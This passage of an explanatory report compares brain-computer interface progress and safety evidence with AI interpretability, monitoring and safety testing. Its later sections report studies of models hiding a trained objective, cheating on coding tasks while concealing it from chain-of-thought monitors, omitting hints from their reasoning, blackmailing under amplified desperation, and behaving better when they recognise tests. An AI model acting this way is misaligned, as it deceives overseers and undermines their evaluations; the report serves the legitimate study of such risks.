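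The first four results below come from journal articles by university teams. The fifth is Neuralink's, as reported in IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The last column shows how often a ten-word sentence would contain no errors if each word had the same independent chance of error.

| Team | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate | Perfect ten-word sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Francisco, 2021 | 50 | 15 | 26% | 5% |
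| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% | 7% |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% | 6% |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% | 78% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | 55% |

Speed rose fivefold between 2021 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. The later gains are in accuracy, and they made it possible for a person to use the technology all day rather than only in demonstrations. The UC Davis participant, Casey Harrell, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He now talks through his implant for up to twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). Neuralink's figures come from one participant's first week, and the company has not said what kind of test it used or whether the results lasted.

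Paradromics, a Texas company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren by phone in her own words. Holding a conversation this way is a harder test than copying sentences researchers chose, and it is closer to what patients want.

Words per minute cannot keep doubling. One more doubling from Neuralink's 75 words a minute would reach the speed of ordinary conversation, around 150. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) argues that there may be a more general limit, citing a survey by Zheng and Meister that found people typing, moving or remembering process only about 10 bits of task-relevant information per second. This measure counts only choices that change the outcome, such as which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so 75 five-letter words a minute amount to about 6 bits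 a second, more than half the proposed limit.

Jiang allows that people may form plans or meanings faster than their bodies can express them, since all existing measurements come from people using their bodies. If people don't, a tenfold increase in electrodes will make communication more reliable but nowhere near ten times as fast. The added electrodes could still reveal much more about the user, such as fatigue, attention, or a word they considered and rejected.

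### Better decoders for electrodes already in place

The software that decodes an implant's signals can be updated without the operation needed to install a new electrode array. In the Stanford study, doubling the number of electrodes cut the error rate by a little under half. At the historical rate, implant makers would take about six years to double the number. In a 2024 competition, programmers worked on stored recordings from the same Stanford participant, and the winning team got the error rate below 6%, compared with 24% in the original live tests. The programmers had an easier task because they did not have to decode in real time. Still, better software reduced errors in one or two years by about as much as two doublings of the number of electrodes might in twelve.

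In live use, Harrell conversed at about 32 words a minute in the 2024 study and later at about 56 at home, with the same electrodes. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink trained a model on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which made calibration several times faster and let users move a cursor faster than able-bodied people do.

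On 28 January 2024, a robot sewed the 64 fine, electrode-bearing threads of a Neuralink implant into the motor cortex of Noland Arbaugh, the company's first patient, in an operation Vance describes in *The Merge*. Over the following weeks, many of the threads slipped out of his brain, about 85% of them according to The Wall Street Journal, and his control of a computer cursor deteriorated. Neuralink left the threads where they were and made its software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons. Arbaugh's cursor control recovered and then exceeded its earlier level.

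According to Reuters, Neuralink knew from animal tests that the implant's threads might retract, but judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. If so, the company had the oversight capacity to detect the risk but chose not to act on what its tests found. During the second patient's operation, surgeons reduced the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. Neuralink reported no retraction in that patient.

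Decoding software cannot recover information that the electrodes never picked up. A language model fills the gaps with likely words, which may not be the ones the user intended. If a patient tries to say "I don't want the operation" and the decoder misses "don't", the result is a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Jiang therefore argues that decoded words should count as a person's own only once the person has recognised and authorised them. This confirmation takes time, which limits how much faster communication can get.

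Premise 1 is therefore roughly accurate for decoders, which improve with AI, but much less accurate for implants. How well anyone can explain what a decoder has learned about the brain is a separate question.

### How many people have implants

Few people have ever had a BCI implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026), a review in Frontiers in Neuroscience, cites a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Another review, which used broader criteria, counted 214. By contrast, well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulators, which send pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

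The number is now rising quickly. Neuralink reported more than 30 participants in November 2026, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It had one participant 34 months earlier, so the count doubled about every seven months, which matches METR's first estimate for AI. Any count that starts at one grows fast at first, so a better guide to the field is that Neuralink and the Chinese company Neuracle have together nearly doubled the earlier total of 67 in three years.

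Companies do not publish these figures on a common schedule, so some of those below are older than others.

| Developer | Electrodes | Position | People | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1,024 | In the brain | More than 30 by November 2026 | Permission for a pivotal trial |
| Synchron | 16 | In a vein | 10 by 2025 | Early trials |
| Paradromics | 421 | In the brain | At least 1 by September 2026 | Early trial |
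| Precision | 1,024 | On the brain's surface | 37 by April 2025, all temporary | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |
| Neuracle (NEO) | 8 | Outside the brain's outer membrane | Roughly 30 in trials | Approved in China |

A pivotal trial is the large final study a company needs before it applies to sell a device. Neuralink says its trial, called LINK, is the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Silverman points out that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental. Precision's figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because its surgeons mostly laid the array on the brain briefly, during operations the patients needed anyway.

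China has gone furthest towards ordinary medical use of BCIs. In March 2026 its regulator approved Neuracle's Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO), which helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects by turning their brain signals into commands for a glove that moves the hand. According to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, NEO is the first invasive BCI system cleared for clinical use. Other Chinese programmes are at an earlier stage. A Beijing team had implanted its 128-electrode Beinao-1 in three people by March 2025 and planned to implant it in ten more that year. StairMed, a Shanghai company, began its first human trial in March 2025.

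The first device to reach the market thus has fewer electrodes than any other in the table. Electrode counts are a good guide to what engineers can build, but they did not determine which implant patients could get first. Opening and closing a hand requires only a few distinct commands, and electrodes that stay outside the brain's membrane do not injure brain tissue.

### The safety record

Xing and colleagues review penetrating, surface and vein-based implants, and conclude that the evidence does not show which type is safest or that any type is generally safe. Safety is hard to assess partly because many publications describe the same patients. The 67 people in long-term trials are the subject of 165 articles. For example, the first report on a surface implant in Utrecht and the seven-year follow-up describe the same woman.

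With groups this small, even a perfect record proves little. Suppose a complication strikes each patient independently with probability $q$. The chance that $n$ patients all escape it is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that is still compatible with seeing no cases, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In SWITCH, Synchron's first trial, four people received implants and none had a blocked vein after a year. With no cases in four patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is 53%, so a complication that affects half of all patients could have gone unseen. In BrainGate, the longest-running trial, 14 people received implants between 2004 and 2021, and none had a device-related infection inside the skull that needed hospital treatment. That rules out a risk above about 19% at the same confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take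 about 300 patients without a single case, several times the combined total in long-term trials up to 2023.

Comparing trials is harder still, because they count different things. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* reports 68 device-related adverse events over 12,203 days, or about two per person per year. SWITCH recorded eight events in four people over one year, which is the same rate for different kinds of events. All eight were mild, mostly bruising or bleeding where surgeons had entered the body, and resolved without treatment. Of BrainGate's 68 events, six were serious and about half were irritation around the incision or the connector that passes through the skin. The rate also depends on how long a trial lasts, because surgical bruising happens only once. If SWITCH had followed its four patients for ten years without another event,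 its rate would have fallen to 0.2 even though the device was no safer.

Xing and colleagues want researchers to record the dates each patient used each version of the hardware and software. Otherwise, doctors may blame the wrong version for a problem that appears soon after an update. This will matter more as companies change decoders more often.

Good performance is also weak evidence that the hardware is sound, as Arbaugh's case showed. Researchers examined 980 electrodes that had been in three people for 2.6 to 5.8 years and found damaged coatings, insulation and tips. For some types of electrode, the damage was only weakly related to electrical performance. In sheep with Synchron's type of implant, the vein wall changed while the electrical readings stayed stable. Doctors usually discover such changes only after they remove a device or the patient dies.

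Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the benefit, which researchers have also measured unevenly. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reviewed 112 studies and found that about 70% reported how well the decoder worked, but only 18% reported clinical outcomes. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* calls for trials that compare implants with existing aids such as eye-tracking and measure hours of daily use and the burden on carers. An implant that types faster than an eye-tracker in a laboratory may not be worth brain surgery to someone who mostly wants to write short messages.

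### Why ten-year safety takes ten years

Some harms take years to appear. Suppose moisture slowly gets through an implant's seal and the device fails in its sixth year. A trial that follows 1,000 people for two years and one that follows 200 people for ten both collect 2,000 person-years of data, but only the second can detect the failure. Enrolling more patients makes estimates of early risks more precise, but it does not help detect failures that happen after the trial ends.

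Engineers can speed up part of the process by keeping devices in hot salt water. They assume that chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C. On that assumption, materials at 67 °C, 30 °C above body temperature, age $2^3 = 8$ times as fast, so 15 months stand in for ten years. This tests seals and insulation reasonably well, but it cannot show how a patient's disease will progress. Nor can it show scarring, because no one can make a living brain react eight times as fast. Animal studies can show how tissue reacts, but not the rate of harm in people.

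Short trials can miss problems that appear years later. A two-year study of the Utrecht patient, who had ALS, would have recorded a complete success. She used her implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. But she used it less after about the sixth year, and after 7.5 years control became too unreliable to continue, although the researchers found no technical fault.

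Long-term evidence is also encouraging. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received electrical stimulation through electrodes in the brain over periods of two to ten years, totaling more than 170 million pulses. The recorded side effects were 53 sensations that briefly outlasted the stimulation, none of them painful. In the person who had used the electrodes for ten years, stimulation still produced a sense of touch. However, researchers gave the stimulation in supervised sessions with strict limits, so the result may not hold for a device that runs all day.

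Neuralink's first patient will not have had the implant for ten years until January 2034, and by then the company will probably be implanting a different device. If the number of neurons recorded doubles every 5.2 years, new devices would record $2^{10/5.2} \approx 3.8$ times as many neurons as those with a ten-year record. With AI's doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of only seven months produces the same factor. Slow hardware progress therefore makes long safety studies much more useful for implants than for AI models. The results also matter to everyone who still has the older device.

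Many patients could not wait if regulators demanded ten years of data before approval. People with ALS typically live two to five years after their first symptoms, so a risk that appears in the eighth year matters less to most of them than being able to talk now. That risk matters more to a 25-year-old with a spinal cord injury. Early evidence from people with ALS will not settle the long-term risk for people with spinal cord injuries, because many participants with ALS will die of the disease before any late fault could appear. LINK will have this problem if, as Neuralink's announcement suggests, it recruits people with ALS.

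### When the maker stops supporting an implant

Patients can lose the use of a working implant if its manufacturer stops supporting it. The California company Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave blind people a crude form of artificial vision. Its main model, the Argus II, had 60 electrodes and worked with a camera mounted on glasses. More than 350 people received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. In 2022 IEEE Spectrum reported that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. Some had to choose between keeping a useless device in the eye and having another operation to remove it.

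Laboratory tests of an implant cannot predict whether its maker will keep paying to support it. *Towards Forever Access for Implanted Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) lists the continuing costs of an implant, including infections, new batteries, repairs and software monitoring, and estimates that these can range from $10,000 to $100,000. A company that expects to profit from its next model has little commercial reason to pay such costs for a few hundred users of the old one.

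Losing an implant does more harm when the implant worked well. A person who loses a poor implant may go back to an eye-tracker, but someone who has talked through a speech implant for years may have stopped using other methods or lost the muscle control those methods require. Xing and colleagues therefore treat the loss of a function that a patient relies on as a safety problem if it risks real harm or leaves the patient with no effective alternative. They want doctors to test a fallback before the operation.

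### Consumer headsets

Companies sell headsets for meditation, sleep tracking and games, often with only a few electrodes. These headsets can distinguish sleep from waking and often detect drowsiness. There is much less evidence that they can identify a particular emotion in daily life, and none that they can read a person's train of thought.

Recordings from a consumer EEG headset can reveal some private facts if someone controls what the wearer sees. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested a cheap gaming headset with 14 electrodes on about 30 volunteers. They flashed pictures of bank cards, faces, places and digits, and looked for a change in voltage that tends to occur about 300 milliseconds after people see something significant to them. Compared with guessing, the recordings reduced uncertainty about facts such as a volunteer's bank or the first digit of their PIN by 15% to 40%.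 For a digit, that is like narrowing ten possibilities to between four and seven. The volunteers had to watch the screen attentively, so a recording made during meditation would be of little use, but a game could hide the pictures among its graphics.

A company can keep headset recordings and analyse them again when decoders improve, so someone who shares their data today cannot know what a later decoder will infer from it. Scalp signals contain a limited amount of information, but nobody has established how much of it today's decoders miss.

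## Understanding trained networks and brains

A speech decoder can turn a paralysed person's brain signals into words although nobody knows how the brain encodes speech. Whether the decoder's makers understand their system depends on which of four abilities the word refers to:

1. *Prediction* is saying in advance what a system will do, including in situations nobody has tried.
2. *Explanation* is showing which parts of a system produce a behaviour, and how.
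3. *Verification* is establishing that a particular output is correct.
4. *Intervention* is changing a system so that its behaviour changes in the intended way and nothing else breaks.

People often have one of these abilities without the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from old records but had no correct account of what caused them. The ability to explain can therefore grow more slowly than capability while the ability to verify keeps up, which is roughly what happened in mathematics in 2026.

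### Aspirin before and after its explanation

Doctors could predict aspirin's effects long before John Vane explained them in 1971. The drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Later work on the same mechanism explained why a small daily dose helps prevent heart attacks. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that blood platelets use in clotting, and platelets cannot make more of it.

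In the early 1980s, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Reported cases in the United States peaked at 555 in 1980 and fell to no more than 36 a year from 1987, after health officials had warned parents. Doctors had missed the danger during eighty years of aspirin use because few children fell ill and the infection could be blamed.

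Vane's explanation, by then a decade old, had not revealed the link either, since knowing one mechanism is little help in predicting harm that arises through another. Researchers found the link by comparing the medicines that sick children and other children had taken.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. Mathematicians can't tell from earlier primes exactly where the next will fall, but they can predict how common primes are on average. If the hypothesis is true, the actual distribution never strays too far from that prediction, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Hundreds of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

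On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the reasoning. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further run that went through 1,484,729 declarations without an error.

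Yates says that checking a major proof usually takes months. This one took a day, and nobody had to understand its main idea. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

No readable paper came with the code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright.

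*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results that came out on the same day by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about idealised fluids with a human-readable proof. The second, also about fluids, had a clear strategy but still needed a properly written proof. The Riemann proof came last. Its verification came one day later, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

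A Lean check covers only the formal statement and its formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for an earlier OpenAI result did not correspond to the written proof published with it. The check therefore gave readers no assurance about the written argument. A proof that people can read can also be faulty. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician released a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

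### The medallists' objection

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but wrote that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

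They argued that the solution of a famous mathematical problem used to be good evidence that human understanding had improved. The person who solved it almost always needed a new idea, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI can produce solutions without that process, the number of solved problems may rise while human understanding does not. Similarly, a school that trains pupils only to pass an exam can raise their scores without improving their understanding.

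In a post eight days before the declaration, Tao (2026) discussed an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The answer would hardly change weather forecasting, and the question was valuable mainly as a source of new methods. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could even do damage, by arriving in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of those methods.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but replied that the standard for understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. That is plausible, and the shortened Riemann proof is early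 evidence for it. Unlike an AI proof, however, each part of the classification had a human author who understood it when it appeared.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) welcomes the proof as a new dawn but also tells students that understanding is the goal. Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematical Understanding* that philosophers have paid less attention to understanding than to how mathematicians can justify what they claim to know. Lean is extremely good at providing that justification.

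The proof is an unusually easy case for the control of AI, because it takes no actions and mathematicians had an exact statement to check it against. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of "this agent will not harm its users". In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) similarly contrasts formal proofs, which anyone can check in minutes, with engineering, biotechnology and defence, where verification lags. Taylor runs an AI company, but the contrast does not depend on the company's products.

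### Features inside a network

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of a trained network to explain it, rather than only checking its outputs. They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number in a network, change any of them and repeat the run exactly.

The first obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and legal citations. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer of a few thousand units represents many more concepts than it has units. It can do this if each concept is a direction, meaning a particular combination of units. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The concepts interfere only slightly as long as few are active at once.

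A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Let $x$ be the list of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is present. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

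The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers call each direction a feature and choose its name by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. Together, the feature's responses and the effect of amplifying it are good evidence that it represents the bridge.

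Coverage was much weaker. The features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rare in the training data were the most likely to be missing, so such a dictionary would probably miss a rare and dangerous concept. Amodei estimated in 2025 that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the dictionary's 34 million features would cover at most about 3% of the concepts, and the 12 million or so that became active would cover closer to 1%.

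In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the features were useful for safety by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted directly to labelled examples of the activations, did better than detectors built on autoencoder features. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoders may still reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which probes cannot do.

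Methods for intervening on a network's internal patterns have continued to improve. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that amplifying a pattern associated with desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Developers can use such a result without fully understanding the model, for instance by setting an alarm for when the pattern becomes strong.

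### Circuits traced by attribution graphs

A feature shows what a network represents, but not how the network uses that information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute made of features, ran a single prompt, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They removed the weak links to produce an attribution graph, then changed features in the original model to test whether the graph was right.

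When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it incorrectly described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

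The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and most of the published examples are successes. Even in successful cases, the graphs capture only part of the computation. They don't show why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, which is sometimes the crucial step.

Anthropic said that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If the work takes two hours for every 50 words, an agent's log of 100,000 words would take 4,000 hours, or about two working years. AI could do much of this work, but somebody would have to know that its explanations were correct.

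Planting a fault and asking people to find it is a better test of methods for understanding a model than collecting convincing examples. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that score AI answers, even when this made its answers worse for users, and to conceal that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but a fourth team that could only converse with the model did not. Several methods worked, including interpretability and searching the training data. The result is stronger evidence for giving auditors deeper access than for any single tool.

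### A model's written reasoning

Reading a chain of thought takes much less work than tracing circuits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning and 60% when it had access only to the actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

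*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often models' reasoning mentions an added hint that changed their answer to a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

Even a 25% disclosure rate is useful for discovering habits. If each case had an independent 25% chance of disclosure, a monitor would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one admission in ten cases. It would still miss three-quarters of single acts, which matters when one act can do permanent damage.

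The hints were also easy to use without much thought. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing without substantial help. Reading the chain of thought is therefore most informative about complicated plans. Later models may be able to do more without writing anything down. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, which suggests that its value is already falling.

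### Amodei's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared the tool he wanted to a brain scan for a general check-up. He thought the tool might be five to ten years away, but that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He worried that such AI would come first, so he called for more interpretability research.

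With 2027 less than a month away, the results above remain well short of the goal. The goal is also hard to test, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems and so nobody can calculate what counts as "most". Researchers can plant faults in a model to have a known list, but these may be easier or harder to find than those that ordinary training produces.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Its explanations leave out too much for anyone to conclude that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Nanda still wants to use it as one safeguard among several. A tool that detects a third of serious faults would be worth having if ordinary tests missed those faults.

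### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty because they cannot compare their explanations with a known answer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard methods of brain research to a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, which dates from 1975 and ran early home computers. They used a simulation to record and alter all 3,510 transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

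"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. The method resembles how neurologists study patients with brain injuries. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of certain others stopped only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed performs some elementary operation that the other games did not use, so it would be a mistake to call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

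They then compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as researchers compare a neuron's activity with what an animal sees. Some transistors appeared to be tuned to brightness, although their function is not to represent it. Activity averaged over whole regions showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but did not play the same role in the chip. A statistical summary of all the activity identified the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But the methods did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

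The study is a limited guide to the brain. A chip has a central clock and little redundancy, while a brain tolerates damage and changes with experience. Games are also too complex to be good experiments. An engineer would have run a program that only added two numbers, and neuroscientists likewise choose simpler tasks when they can.

Even so, Jonas and Kording had complete, noiseless data, which no brain researcher has, so their study of the chip shows that better recordings alone need not produce an explanation. The same warning applies to interpretability, where removing a unit and seeing what fails is a basic method. The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence than removing a transistor because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and got it.

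### Treating and decoding a brain without a theory of it

Deep brain stimulation was discovered by accident during surgery for tremor. Surgeons treated tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, after testing the spot with electric current. In 1987 Alim-Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble noticed that rapid pulses stopped the tremor without destroying tissue. A German trial published in 2006 followed 156 people with advanced Parkinson's disease for six months. Quality-of-life scores improved by about a quarter in those who received stimulators and hardly changed in those on medication alone.

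Researchers still disagree about why deep brain stimulation works. Because stimulation has much the same effect as destroying the target area, many first thought it silenced neurons. Later recordings showed that it also excites the fibres leading out of the area. Another theory is that the pulses disrupt an abnormal rhythm, and several of these effects may contribute. Even without an agreed explanation, a reliable correlation can be enough to improve control. In 2025 US regulators approved a stimulator that adjusts its output in response to a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as Parkinson's symptoms worsen.

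The treatment's success with movement did not transfer easily to depression. Brain scans had suggested that one region was overactive in depressed patients, and small studies of stimulating it looked promising. Holtzheimer and colleagues reported a trial of 90 people in 2017. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of those whose devices were off. About half had responded after two years, but by then every device was on, so there was no comparison group. The researchers' explanation was persuasive, but it took a controlled trial to show how little it had established. A better theory might have identified the right patients or target.

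Speech decoders need even less theory, since training only has to adjust a network until it predicts the right sounds. In a 2023 study, Willett and colleagues at Stanford put electrodes in two brain regions, one that controls movement and part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing speech. Contrary to the textbook account, the signals from Broca's area contained almost no useful information about the words, and the decoder relied on the movement region.

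When researchers don't know how the brain encodes information, it is harder to predict what else a decoder will pick up. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues, also at Stanford, found that imagined speech produces weaker versions of the same patterns as attempted speech. A decoder could therefore detect words that a user was only thinking. Knowing this, the researchers could train the decoder to ignore imagined speech, or keep it switched off until the user imagined a password. They didn't need a full theory of speech to remove this specific risk.

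### How much understanding control requires

The history of aspirin and brain stimulation supports the view that testing is enough. Doctors controlled both well without agreeing on how they worked, and the depression trial showed that an expectation encouraged by the explanation was wrong. This history fits Kapoor's argument that people can make AI safe without explaining its inner workings. Tests also measure behaviour, which is what people care about, while an attribution graph may be accurate and still omit the part that matters.

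But a drug trial works because later patients resemble those in the trial and a tablet acts the same way whoever is watching. A model that can tell when it is being tested may break that link. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $q$ when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it mistakes a share $s$ of the tests for real situations, the chance that $n$ independent tests reveal nothing is

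$$(1 - sq)^n$$

Suppose $q$ is 1% and $n$ is 10,000. If the model takes every test for real, testers should see about 100 failures. If it takes only one test in a thousand for real, they have a 90% chance of seeing none. If it takes no tests for real ($s = 0$), running more tests will not reveal these failures.

This may happen simply because the model has learned different habits for situations that look like tests, without plotting anything. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, which raises $s$, or by examining the model's internal workings. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns related to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then behaved worse in some tests. They could therefore tell, without a complete explanation of the model, that its ordinary scores made its behaviour look somewhat better than it was. However, they could not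 be sure that they had suppressed every pattern by which it recognised a test.

A company also doesn't need to understand an agent as well if it limits the agent's permissions. These limits work whether or not the model recognises tests, provided the software enforcing them is sound. If an agent must be able to delete backups or send money, the company needs to know how it will behave when it has no reason to think it is being tested. Passing ordinary tests does not establish that, and neither does explaining the model's behaviour on a quarter of the prompts.

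## Safety testing of AI models

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, to judge its risk. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company, testers might build a replica of the company's network, tell the model to attack it, and see how far it gets. If it makes no progress, they infer that it will not break in during real use because it did not do so in the test.

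A capability evaluation supports a stronger conclusion about safety than a behaviour evaluation. In a capability evaluation, testers do everything they can to make the model succeed at a task, and if it still fails they conclude that it can't do the task. This conclusion holds whoever uses the model. In a behaviour evaluation, testers put a capable model in a situation that encourages misbehaviour, and if it behaves well they conclude that it won't misbehave, but this holds only for situations similar to the test.

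AI companies have relied heavily on the argument that their models can't cause harm. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a member of METR's staff, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify their releases partly by putting upper limits on the risk. A low score on a hard benchmark provides such a limit. Once a model scores highly, the company has to argue that the model won't cause harm even if it could, which is much harder to establish by testing.

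### Benchmarks reach their ceiling

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was extremely hard for AI in early 2024, but the best models were close to full marks about a year later. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. A pupil who spells all twenty words in a test correctly might know a few hundred words or fifty thousand.

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had used tests to rule this out for earlier models, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests' scale, so they could no longer rule it out. The company instead surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't do the job. They may well have been right, but outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff, and a "no" doesn't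 show how close the model came.

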